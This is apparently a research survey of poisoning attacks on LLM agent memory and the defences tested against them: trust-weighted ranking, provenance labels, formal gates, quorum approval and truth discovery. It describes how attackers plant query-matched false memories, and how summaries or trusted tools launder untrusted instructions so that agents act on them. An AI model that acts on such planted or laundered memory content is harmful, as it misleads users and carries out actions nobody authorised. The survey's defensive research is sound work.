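In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems and found that attacks worked on all of them, though to very different degrees. They planted one instruction in one tool result and followed it through later tasks. Sometimes the agent kept retrieving the original entry. In other cases it acted on the instruction and saved a record of doing so, which created a second copy of the instruction.

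### False answers in 1.2% of a memory

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured the damage that made-up facts can do to Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, Quantify Labs. The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which each answer is somewhere in about 50 sessions of chat history. Aegis saved each exchange as a separate memory, which gave roughly 250 memories per question. It then retrieved the 15 best matches, and a language model had to answer from those alone or say that it didn't know. With the original history, accuracy on a sample of 120 questions was 0.850.

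For the attack, another model wrote a false answer to each question and three short exchanges that stated it in the question's own wording. For example, a user had 20 Spotify playlists according to the history, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The text contained no commands, and Karunanidhi did not try to tune it to the search method. The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store, but accuracy fell to 0.300.

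False text made up more than that 1.2% of what the model read. Three of the 15 memories retrieved for each question (20%) were false, so all three exchanges planted for that question were retrieved. One of them ranked first for every question.

The attacker in this test knew the questions in advance, and the model that wrote the false statements had the true answers. An attacker who had to guess the questions would probably do worse. This attacker made only one attempt, so one who could try different wordings and watch the results might do better.

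### Why a filter can't detect a false statement

Aegis checks each new memory for malformed input, for passwords and other secrets, and for known patterns of injected commands. In some cases, a language model then judges the memory as well. These four checks rejected none of the 360 false memories.

In a separate test, the best version of the full set of checks caught 83.2% of commands hidden in tool results and flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words, so the checks were not simply weak. The paper's abstract reports a 1.5% false-alarm rate alongside the 83.2%, but that rate is for the first three checks alone, which caught 62% of the hidden commands.

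An injected command is recognisable because it tells the model to do something. "You have 15 playlists" and "You have 20 playlists" have the same form, so only someone who knows the user's account can tell which is true. Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would not change this if it had access only to the text. A filter that already had the correct information could catch the false statement, but then the agent wouldn't need the memory.

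A filter could compare each new claim with the rest of the store and detect that counts of 15 and 20 playlists conflict. But it couldn't distinguish a lie from an update, since the user may have deleted five playlists. Similarly, a forum post that gives a new default timeout for axios could be wrong or describe a new version.

### How far trust can outweigh similarity

Aegis has a second defence, which works when the agent searches its memory. It gives each memory a trust value based on the channel it came through. Conversations with the user count as internal and get 0.7, while web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents count as untrusted and get 0. The ranking score adds this value to the similarity between the memory and the query:

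$$\text{score} = w_s \times \text{similarity} + w_t \times \text{trust} + \text{other terms}$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much similarity and trust count. Suppose a false, untrusted memory has similarity $s_f$, a genuine internal one has $s_g$, and the other terms are equal. The false memory ranks higher if

$$w_s s_f > w_s s_g + 0.7\,w_t \quad\text{or}\quad s_f - s_g > \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

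Aegis shipped with $w_s$ = 0.60 and $w_t$ = 0.15, which makes the right-hand side 0.175. Trust could therefore protect a genuine memory only if the false one was less than 0.175 ahead on similarity. The false memories had gained 0.32 in similarity by copying the question's wording. A false memory with a similarity of 0.82 would score 0.492 and outrank a genuine one with a similarity of 0.50, which would score 0.405.

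The experimental result matched the calculation. With the shipped weights, accuracy was 0.317, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.300 without trust ranking. Karunanidhi writes that the weight had been chosen by intuition, and that the problem could have been found beforehand with these few lines of algebra.

The obvious fix is to give trust more weight. With $w_s$ = 0.45 and $w_t$ = 0.35, the margin rises to 0.544, well above 0.32. In the same example, the genuine memory scores 0.470 and the false one 0.369. Accuracy rose to 0.475, and a false memory ranked first for only 2% of questions.

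### When the stronger weight hides the answer

In that test, every untrusted memory was false, so the label was enough to identify the attack. Karunanidhi then ran two more tests in which genuine text also carried the untrusted label. In one, the label covered 18.7% of the store but none of the exchanges that held the answers. In the other, the store had no false memories, and the exchanges that held the answers were labeled untrusted.

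| Memories labelled untrusted | Accuracy, trust ignored | Accuracy, stronger weight |
|---|---|---|
| False memories only | 0.300 | 0.475 |
| False memories and honest text without the answer | 0.317 | 0.700 |
| Honest text with the answer (no attack) | 0.858 | 0.042 |

Karunanidhi calls the 0.700 an upper limit on the benefit. The stronger weight removed a lot of honest but irrelevant text along with the false statements, which made the questions easier.

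The drop to 0.042 follows from the same formula. If the answer is in an untrusted memory with a similarity of 0.80, that memory scores 0.36. A trusted memory with a similarity of 0.30 scores 0.38 and ranks above it. Only 15 memories reach the model, so 15 loosely related trusted ones are enough to exclude the answer. In a store of 250 exchanges, this happened for all 120 questions.

In about 96% of its answers, the model answered that it didn't know. That is safer than repeating a false statement, but an attacker who can get a genuine document saved through an untrusted channel can remove it from the agent's answers. A cautious builder could also suppress genuine documents by accident, for instance by labelling all forum posts untrusted.

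The stronger weight also seems to have suppressed honest untrusted memories more than false ones. The honest ones disappeared completely from the results in both later tests, while false memories still filled 8.8% of the places in the first test, or about 1.3 of the 15. The memories came from different stores, so the comparison is rough, but the difference makes sense because the attacker had written the false memories to resemble the questions and nobody had done that for the honest ones.

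Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this kind of formula would work. A weight that overcomes the attacker's gain in similarity will also push out honest untrusted text, because ordinary memories differ from one another in similarity by about as much. The experiment tried only two weights and one search model, so the conclusion depends partly on that argument. A search model that spread its similarity scores more widely might allow a workable weight.

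### Reserving places in the results

Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many places untrusted memories can take in the search results, instead of lowering their scores. Trusted memories would keep most of the places, however closely a false statement matched the question. A few places would remain for untrusted memories, so an answer found only there could still appear. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this.

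A limit of three untrusted memories out of 15 would have changed nothing in the original attack, because the attacker planted exactly three per question. A limit of one would have let in only one false statement, but honest answers from untrusted sources would have had to compete with the attacker's text for the single place. The model would still have to resolve conflicts between trusted and untrusted memories.

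Karunanidhi's stake in Aegis is a reason for caution about the paper's comparisons with rival filters. It matters less for the ranking results, in which the company's default setting failed and its replacement hid correct answers.

### Trust that wording can lower but not raise

In Aegis, trust depends only on the channel. Memory systems can also use a claim's wording, since people often signal doubt with phrases such as "I think" or "if I recall". *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests this with Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each candidate answer to a question, such as which database a project uses. Each new statement shifts the probabilities according to its reliability *r*, a number from 0 to 1.

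A language model estimated reliability from the wording. It gave hedged false statements an average of 0.25 and confident ones, such as an announcement that someone had "verified" a move to the database MongoDB, an average of 0.96. An attacker can simply write confidently, so Singh added a cap:

$$r = \min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})$$

Here "provenance" is the trust tier of the channel and "content" is the score for wording. A hesitant remark from a trusted user gets a low *r*, but a confident lie from a web page with a tier of 0.2 can't get an *r* above 0.2.

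In a simulation, four trusted statements established the true answer before an attacker added false statements through a channel with a tier of 0.2. The table shows how often the false answer won.

| How the memory chooses an answer | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The newest statement wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The majority wins | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
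| Reliability capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Majority voting worked until the lies outnumbered the four true statements. The capped version withstood even 50 lies because of how Nous updates its probabilities. If there are two candidate answers, a statement with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by

$$\frac{r}{1-r}$$

With *r* = 0.2, this is 0.25, so each repetition makes the false answer less likely. With *r* = 0.5, a statement has no effect, and above that, enough repetitions will make the false answer prevail. Singh found that the defence held up to a tier of 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

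That limit applies only when there are two candidate answers. Under the same update formula with *n* candidates, a statement counts in favor of its own answer once *r* exceeds 1/*n*. With five candidates, a channel with a tier of 0.2 is already at the limit.

Because of the formula, the cap can also lower accuracy. When a low-tier source correctly reports a change, Nous can treat the report as evidence against the change. Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a tier of 0.3, and average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. In the scenarios with the most conflicting statements, it fell to 21%.

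Singh set the tiers by hand, acting as an oracle, the computer science term for a source of correct answers that a real system would not have. The results therefore show how the rule works when every channel already has a suitable tier. They also rest on the assumption that false text keeps its low tier when a trusted tool passes it on.

Reliability scores matter only when sources disagree. When Singh replaced the probabilities in Nous with a rule that the newest statement takes precedence, accuracy on a benchmark of ordinary conversations did not fall.

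### Trust learned from a track record

A memory system can also adjust trust according to how each source has behaved. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a shared memory that scores each agent writing to it. In the tests, the score was

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where *α* grows with good behaviour, such as consistent writes, and *β* grows with bad behaviour, such as writes that contradict established facts. Each agent started with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, for a score of 0.667. The system stops an agent from writing once its score falls below 0.3.

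In a simulation with nine honest agents and one attacker, the honest agents ended with an average score of 0.946 and the attacker with 0.048. An attacker that first behaved well was harder to catch. Its score was 0.902 after 100 normal operations and 0.249 after 100 harmful ones. If each harmful operation adds the same amount to *β*, the score would drop below 0.3 only after about 77 harmful operations, when most of the false claims would already be in the store.

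Bhardwaj simulated the good and bad signals, so the test doesn't show how well a real system would recognise bad behaviour. Contradiction alone is a poor guide because it misses lies on new subjects and flags honest corrections. The trust score also belongs to the agent that wrote the memory, so when a reliable agent copies a false forum post, the post gets that agent's high score. At the time of the paper, the system did not use trust scores to rank search results.

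*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that changes an agent's score only when someone outside the memory has judged whether its claim was right. A new agent starts at 0.5, and each subject has its own score, so a good record in programming doesn't count in medicine. Scores also move halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days, so an agent with a score of 0.9 that stops contributing would be at 0.7 a month later.

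When two claims conflict, the system averages this trust score for each claim with scores for how recent the claim is and how strong its evidence is. If the two averages differ by less than 0.05, it keeps both claims and leaves the conflict unresolved.

Jlassi and colleagues tested the value of learned trust in a simulated multi-agent memory by comparing their system with a version that fixed every agent's trust at 0.5. With learned trust, the system settled 57.7% of conflicts and got 69.2% of those right. With fixed trust, it settled 32.6% and got 63.2% right. A rule that accepts the newest claim settled nearly all conflicts but got only 58.8% right, and it replaced a correct claim with a wrong one almost twice as often as the system with learned trust did.

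Leaving so many conflicts open lowers overall accuracy. When unsettled cases are counted as failures, the newest-claim rule was right more often, at 56.8% compared with 39.9%. The choice between the two methods depends on whether the agent can wait for more evidence or has to act now.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

Often nobody is available to judge which claims were right. Researchers on *truth discovery* try to work out the truth and the reliability of the sources at the same time, using only the sources' agreements and disagreements. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied this idea to the web at Google. In its basic form, the method works in a loop:

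1. Start by assuming that every source is equally accurate, for example 80%.
2. Estimate how likely each claim is to be true, giving more weight to accurate sources.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability that its claims are true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For step 2, suppose a question has one true answer and *n* equally likely false ones. A source with accuracy *A* then multiplies the relative weight of its answer by

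$$\frac{nA}{1-A}$$

With five possible false answers, a source that is 90% accurate contributes a factor of 45, and one that is 60% accurate contributes 7.5. Two independent 60% sources that agree have a combined factor of about 56, so they narrowly outweigh the 90% source.

Dong and colleagues also had to account for mistakes by the programs that extracted facts from web pages, which earlier work had found to be far more common than mistakes on the pages themselves. In one illustration, five programs read eight pages about Barack Obama's nationality and produced 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", although four of the pages gave the USA and only two gave Kenya. The researchers therefore estimated the accuracy of the programs and the websites separately. An agent's store has the same problem, because a support error made by the agent can look like a source error on the page.

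The researchers applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 5.6 million websites for trustworthiness. When they checked 100 sites with scores above 0.9 by hand, 85 met all their criteria for trustworthiness. Only 20 of those 85 ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of how other pages link to a site. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Forums often had low trust scores too.

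Nearly three-quarters of the pages in the data yielded fewer than five facts, which is little evidence for scoring each page separately. The researchers therefore combined small sources with others from the same site, which makes the estimates more reliable but hides differences between users of the same forum.

A later paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), adapts the loop for language models that answer from retrieved documents. Its method turns claims in the documents into questions, compares the sources' answers, and uses the resulting weights when answering users.

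### When sources copy one another

The calculation for two 60% sources is valid only if the sources are independent. If one copied the other, their combined factor should be 7.5 instead of 56, and the 90% source should easily outweigh them. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, use five sources that list where computer scientists work to illustrate the problem. Source 1 is right every time. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 added a mistake of its own.

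| Researcher | Source 1 (correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MS |
| Dewitt | MSR | MSR | UWisc | UWisc | UWisc |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | UW | UW | UW |

With only the first three sources, a majority vote gets four researchers right and ties on Carey. Adding the two copies makes the vote wrong for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. If the loop then scored the sources against these results, source 3 would score 100%, although it is right about only two of the five researchers. Source 1 would score 40%. The next round would give even more weight to the copied errors.

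Shared mistakes, such as the misspelling "putaitve" in protein records, are the best sign of copying. Accurate sources agree on the truth even when they are independent, but they rarely make the same mistake because there are many ways to be wrong. If two independent sources are each 60% accurate and there are five possible false answers, they give the same false answer 3.2% of the time. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, this rises to about 33%, while their chance of sharing a true answer rises only from 36% to about 55%.

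Dong and colleagues tested the idea on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting was right for 71% of them. Allowing for each store's accuracy raised this to 79%, and also allowing for copying raised it to 87%. The stores that others copied most were not especially reliable, since a vote among those stores alone was right for 58% of the books.

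The method has to estimate which answers are false before it can recognise shared mistakes. If the copies are in the majority, their mistakes look true and the method misses the copying. Detecting copying across billions of web pages also takes a lot of computation, and the Google researchers left it as an open problem.

AI agents can have this problem even if they never see each other's answers, because many run on the same language model. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, tested 13 agents built on five models. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the six agents in the largest group shared a model and were right less than half the time. Standard truth-discovery methods ranked this group most reliable because its members agreed with one another.

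Berti-Equille's remedy is to count each group of related agents as about one vote, using either a record of which model each agent runs on or how often the agents give the same answer. Neither requires guessing which answers are true. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 71.6% on 160 questions and from 67.4% to 70.7% on 10,000 questions.

Reducing a group's influence helps only when the group is less accurate than the other agents. In tests with thousands of combinations of agents, reducing the largest group's influence lowered accuracy when that group was also the most accurate. Berti-Equille found no way to tell whether a group was less accurate than the others without knowing some correct answers. With just 20 questions whose answers were known, picking the most accurate agent beat every method of combining the agents' answers on three of the four benchmarks.

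## Formal proofs and gate tests: keeping an item's origin through summaries

Trust-weighted ranking works only if a stored item still has the right origin label when the agent retrieves it. Agents can lose that label because they usually rewrite what they read before saving it. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes provenance loss, in which the source information disappears, from laundering, in which the rewritten item also seems more authoritative than its origin justifies. To prevent both, several groups have built *gates*, programs that check an item's origin before the agent may act on it.

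### How an item loses its origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways this can happen:

- *The agent summarises outside text.* A web page tells readers to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up, and the agent saves this in its own words. Weeks later a user mentions backups. The agent finds what looks like its own note and follows it.
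- *A trusted tool repeats the text.* The tool is genuine, but a stranger wrote the passage it returns. If the store records only the tool's name, the passage gets the tool's level of trust.
- *Several sources appear to agree.* One person controls all of them, but a system that counts agreement treats them as confirmation. Language models are also swayed by repetition.

Laundering can happen even when the text is true and contains no hidden command. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of the note "The user lives in Seattle". An agent could write it after hearing from the user or after reading someone else's report, but only the user's own statement justifies changing the user's profile. Laundering can also happen without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes agents whose routine memory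 updates create permissions that nobody gave.

### How often summaries lose the origin

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came from a source with no authority over the matter. They then tested seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from real products, with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

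In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorised claim gained authority when the model saved it, and the remaining combination saved none of those claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, saved 17.8% with too much authority and saved 8.2% with the right limits, so about two-thirds of the claims they saved had too much authority. When the researchers told the models to keep the claim, the share with too much authority rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Also telling them to record who had made the claim, and how firmly, cut this to 9.9%.

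*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* measured how often notes lost the origin of their source text separately from how often the attacks succeeded. In one test, the small model Qwen2.5 3B wrote notes from outside text containing an unauthorised request. The notes presented the outside text as the user's history or an approved procedure in 95 of 96 cases (99.0%), while the agent carried out the request in a later task in 8 (8.3%).

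The attack rate counts only what the agent did in one later task, but the altered notes remain in the store for other tasks and perhaps other models. When the larger Qwen2.5 14B wrote the notes, the attack rate was 49.0%. With every model in this test, at least 95.8% of the notes had lost their origin. A builder who measured only attacks could wrongly conclude that the first store was nearly safe.

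### Why a readable source note is not enough

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* found that writing the source into the note did not reduce attack success in any of three sets of model-written notes. The success rate rose from 86.7% to 96.7% in one set and from 8.3% to 21.9% in another, and stayed at 100% in the third. The notes still contained the requested action, and nothing stopped the agent from taking it. Filtering ordinary summaries by source didn't help either, because those summaries had already lost the source.

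The researchers' full system keeps the source in a separate field that the model can't edit, and a program checks this field before the agent uses a tool. With both parts in place, the system blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in these tests. The models that wrote the notes were fairly old, and most were small.

Kwon also found that warning agents about a memory had limited value. Agents that relied on a planted note about Alice's administrator status wrongly granted 72% of requests. An "unverified" tag lowered this to 28–52%, depending on the model. An instruction not to trust the memory prevented wrong decisions, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

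Explicit labels did much better in Zhan and colleagues' tests. Agents took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases when the note had no source and 40.5% when its text named one. Adding a separate label for the note's authority reduced this to 2.7%. Stating what a note may be used for in a label seems to help more than naming its source, although some models largely ignored labels in Motwani's later six-model comparison, described below.

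### Louck's rule

Louck's system doesn't rely on the model to respect a label. When the agent saves an item, a program outside the model assigns one of three labels according to the channel:

$$\text{untrusted} < \text{agent} < \text{trusted}$$

A summary inherits the lowest trust label among its inputs, so a note that combines a user's message with a forum post is untrusted. Likewise, if the agent gives a trusted tool untrusted text, the result is untrusted.

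The gate checks *consequential actions*, such as making a payment, changing a setting or sending data. If the key value in the action, such as an account number, comes from untrusted memory, the gate allows the action only under one of two conditions:

- At least *k* independent trusted parties support the value. The default is *k* = 2.
- The user gives fresh approval for this particular action. The approval covers the tool, the value and the amount, and works only once.

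"Independent" parties have separate identities and administrators and don't get their data from the same place. A company's own registry and a bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two services from one supplier would not. In Louck's tests, two compromised parties that shared a data source succeeded 67% of the time against a gate that simply counted parties, but never against one that checked for the connection. Two independent compromised parties still succeeded 67% of the time, but failed when the gate required three parties.

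Kwon's experiments also support asking for a second source. When agents could check the note about Alice against an official directory, the three models tested made the right decision every time. But the directory was always correct, so the test doesn't show what happens when the second source is also wrong.

The inheritance rule becomes useless if "inputs" is defined too broadly. Zhan and colleagues tried giving every note the label of the least trusted source in the conversation. Agents then completed only 5.1% of legitimate tasks, because almost any conversation contains something untrusted. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* instead gives each claim the lowest label among only the sources that support it.

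### What the proof establishes

Louck described the system in TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can change step by step, and used a program to examine every state that a small version can reach. This version has three memory slots, at most two sessions and *k* = 2. There are three results:

1. An attacker can fool any gate that relies on an item's wording, or on a link to its source that rewriting can break. The program found a sequence that does so: save untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
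2. If the system does not record the origin when it saves an item, an attack can succeed.
3. With Louck's full rule, no untrusted item causes a consequential action without the required support or approval in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

The counterexample in the first result also applies to larger systems, because any system that allows the same three steps has the same flaw. The third result may not hold in larger systems, because checking 3,270 states rules out every failure in the small version but not failures that need a fourth item or a third session.

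To extend it, Louck had the program start from every state that satisfies the safety condition, including states the system can't normally reach, and check that no single step breaks the condition. Louck then argued by hand that none of the steps depends on the number of slots or sessions. That argument looks sound, but no program has checked it.

The safety result also follows closely from the design, because the only step that performs an action first checks the condition that the theorem guarantees. The proof adds that other steps, such as paraphrasing, can't get around this check.

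The theorem assumes that the program labels every channel correctly. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* tested the failure of a similar assumption by forging 10% of confirmations, and 8.8% of attacks got past its gate. A real system must also work out which stored value the agent used. One of Louck's supporting studies did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

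Correct labels can also be insufficient within one session. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) points out that a rule based only on origin accepts genuine user messages even if they are repeated, out of order or incomplete. If a summary keeps "pay this invoice" but drops "cancel that payment", the rule still accepts the payment instruction because it came from the user.

Louck also tested the rule on eight models. Attacks that disguised an item's origin succeeded 68% of the time with no defence or with trust scores based on wording, and 47% of the time with a gate that followed links between items. With Louck's rule, no attack succeeded in 192 attempts by each route, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

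Louck modelled the link-following gate on *MemLineage*, which had reported no successful attacks on three simulated workloads. Louck's version treated an item as trusted if the link to its source was missing. A stricter version that blocked such items stopped the attacks that used summaries, but 74% of those that used a trusted tool still succeeded. The stricter version also blocked legitimate actions whenever the origin was unclear.

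### PerMIT and approval by many users

Louck's gate lets the agent read untrusted text and use it in answers. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system that hides such text from the main model. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory and returns only a reference to what it found. Before the main model can read or use the text, a gate shows the exact words and their source to a person or another model, who decides whether to approve them.

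The researchers proved two properties and checked the main single-user proofs with Lean 4, a program for verifying mathematics:

- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or that someone approved, word for word, for that tool.
- Untrusted text can't affect what the main model does except through what the gate displays and the decisions made there.

These proofs cover sessions of any length, and the second property covers the agent's answers as well as its actions. But PerMIT's approvals are broader than Louck's single-use ones. Once a user has approved an account number for the payment tool, the agent can reuse that number in a different payment, and the user may never review the new combination of account and amount.

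PerMIT also lets users share approvals. Once *N* users (the *quorum*) have approved an item for a tool, the item becomes available to everyone without further checks. If someone rejects an item, the process stops and a panel of later users decides. In the main example, *N* is 10, and 20 of the panel's 31 members must accept an item to clear it. The attacker controls two identities, one of which can join the panel.

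Suppose an honest reviewer catches a bad item with probability *q*. The chance that it becomes available to everyone in one attempt is at most

$$(1-q)^{N-2} + P$$

The first term is the chance that all the honest reviewers in the quorum miss a bad item, and *P* is the chance that the panel wrongly clears it. With *q* = 0.6, the first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, and *P* is about 0.83%, which gives a limit of 0.90%. A larger quorum would reduce only the first term, so the limit could never fall below 0.83%. If honest reviewers caught 50% of bad items instead of 60%, the limit would rise to about 10%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the quality of reviewers matters more than the size of the quorum.

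The risk also rises when reviewers make the same mistakes, as agents running on the same model may. The limit applies to each attempt, so repeated attempts add to the risk. Unlike the single-user proofs, the proofs about sharing have not been checked by computer.

In a practical test, groups of up to 90 agents built shared notes for telephone support tasks. None of 12 planted passages gained general approval. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an attack with a 20% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 12 times. Filtering also seemed to remove useful material. In the largest groups, all three models scored higher with the unfiltered notes than with the approved ones (0.88 versus 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.6).

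Jiang and colleagues object to one of Louck's comparisons. Louck tested a defence modelled on CaMeL and Fides, two systems that track untrusted data while an agent works, and it performed no better than no defence. But Louck's version treated everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so the gate had nothing to block. Jiang and colleagues have a competing system, but their objection is fair, and readers can check it against Louck's own description of the test. The result shows that a defence fails if it treats everything in memory as trusted, but not that CaMeL or Fides would fail if they kept labels on stored items.

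### A trusted label on a false claim

All these proofs concern what an item may cause an agent to do, not whether the item is true. Jiang and colleagues write that trust in PerMIT "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness".

Louck's gate can work as designed and still let an agent act on a false claim or delay it from acting on a true one. Suppose a user tells an agent that axios times out after two minutes by default. The claim is false but correctly labelled "trusted", and the agent may change a program's settings because of it. If a forum post gave the right default, it would be correctly labelled "untrusted", and the gate would block the same kind of change until someone confirmed the value.

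Labels don't reveal support errors either. If an agent reads a correct forum post and writes down the wrong number, the label "untrusted" is still accurate. Louck's gate would let the agent repeat that number in an answer, because answering isn't a consequential action.

### What gated memory costs

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested such a gate in November with six models. Each run simulated 60 sessions of office work, such as paying suppliers, and each model faced 150 planted items in total. Motwani compared a plain store, a store whose labels the model could see, and a store in which a program enforced the labels. Separate runs without planted items measured how much the gate hindered ordinary work.

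| Model | Attack success: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Correct without asking: no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
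| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Visible labels were nearly enough for four models, but not for Llama or Terra. This difference between models helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about labels. Here too, switching models could change how an agent behaves, unless a program enforces the labels.

With enforcement, every model completed 86% of ordinary requests correctly without involving the user. Each run had 15 legitimate facts that came only from outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. Each fact required one exchange with the user, which made 15 exchanges in 105 requests, or about 14%. The store then kept the answer as the user's own statement, so the agent didn't need to ask again. The number of exchanges therefore depends on the number of outside facts, not the number of requests. If the same 15 facts had covered 1,050 requests, only about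 1.4% of requests would have required an exchange.

Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku responded to the untrusted label by asking the user for the information. Llama tried to use the value, so the program stopped it and asked the user for confirmation. Llama's safety therefore depended on how careful the user was: attacks on Llama never succeeded when the user approved no bad values, but succeeded 5% of the time when the user approved a tenth of them and 15% of the time when the user approved half.

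The cautious models asked more questions when labels were shown but not enforced. When the store merged a user's answer with an untrusted note on the same subject, the result became untrusted, and the model asked again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges, 80 were about something the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate prevented these repeat questions.

Some details were also lost because untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions, whether planted or genuine. With enforcement, 1% to 7% of requests needed a detail that was no longer in the store or that the model had never saved.

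These drawbacks are compatible with earlier reports of full utility because the studies counted different things. Louck's gate allowed every legitimate action that two independent parties supported. It prompted the user about actions without that support, and Louck did not count those prompts as lost utility. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, the legitimate high-risk tasks already had a recorded confirmation. Zhan and colleagues reported that labels reduced unauthorised actions from 59 to 0 in 350 cases, while completed legitimate tasks went from 139 to 140. In their legitimate tasks, the user had already stated the necessary fact, so there was nothing to confirm.

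Counting requests that the user confirms as successes raises Llama's success rate with enforcement from 86% to 96%. Other designs may block more legitimate actions. Motwani cites the study of permissions that nobody gave, in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

Motwani's tasks were artificial, the planted text did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user might not know a supplier's new account number, or might copy it from the same fraudulent email. The 14% is therefore a first measurement of one design. Motwani wrote that design instead of running Louck's code.

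Labels also made it possible to remove bad items later. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained planted text. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the planted items the models had saved stayed in the store, because the agents' notes did not record their sources. With labels, none remained. But the system labelled notes by session, so withdrawing a document would also delete genuine facts that the agent had saved after reading it in the same session. Motwani did not measure how many were lost.

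## Designing an agent knowledge store from this evidence

Motwani could remove most planted notes only when the store had labelled each note with its origin. A store that also has to handle expired claims, disputes and honest mistakes must record more than each note's origin. Researchers have tested many of the necessary parts separately, but not all of them together. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues found that none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets they catalogued covers the complete chain of provenance.

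### What each record holds

A record for the Node.js claim in the Stack Overflow thread about axios could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Finding behind the field |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Node.js 12 servers cut off a request after two minutes | Without the version number, the claim became false within five weeks |
| Exact passage | ChrisG's own words, with the address and a saved copy of the page | Checkers find support errors by comparing a claim with its source |
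| Channel | Web page, untrusted (a program sets this) | Anyone who can write a label can claim a better source |
| Dates | Posted 18 September 2019, plus the dates of saving and of every check | A new note can contain an old claim |
| Derivation | A language model extracted it from one post | One faulty rule or model can produce thousands of claims |
| Status | Current | Wikidata's editors treat expired values and errors differently |
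| Links | The post it rests on, and the notes that rest on it | Wrong protein labels survived in copies after someone had corrected the original |

The status can be current, expired, disputed or deprecated, and a deprecated claim also needs a reason. The store can't work out the status from the link to the source, because the link can remain correct after the claim is out of date. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a memory for teams of agents, gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation that remains traceable after someone cancels the booking. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) similarly defines a stale memory as one whose content the current record has withdrawn.

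A claim can also be current but need checking because something it depends on has changed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, use a separate label for this, "needs verification". When new evidence replaces a fact, their system gives that label to the claims the fact supported and marks decisions based on those claims as "historical only". It keeps the old text in case someone asks what used to be true. The idea comes from truth maintenance systems, programs from the late 1970s that recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons no longer held.

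The evidence for PACMI is thin. In a test with 300 questions, turning off the spread of labels raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also supplied the links between memories, which a real store would have to record for itself.

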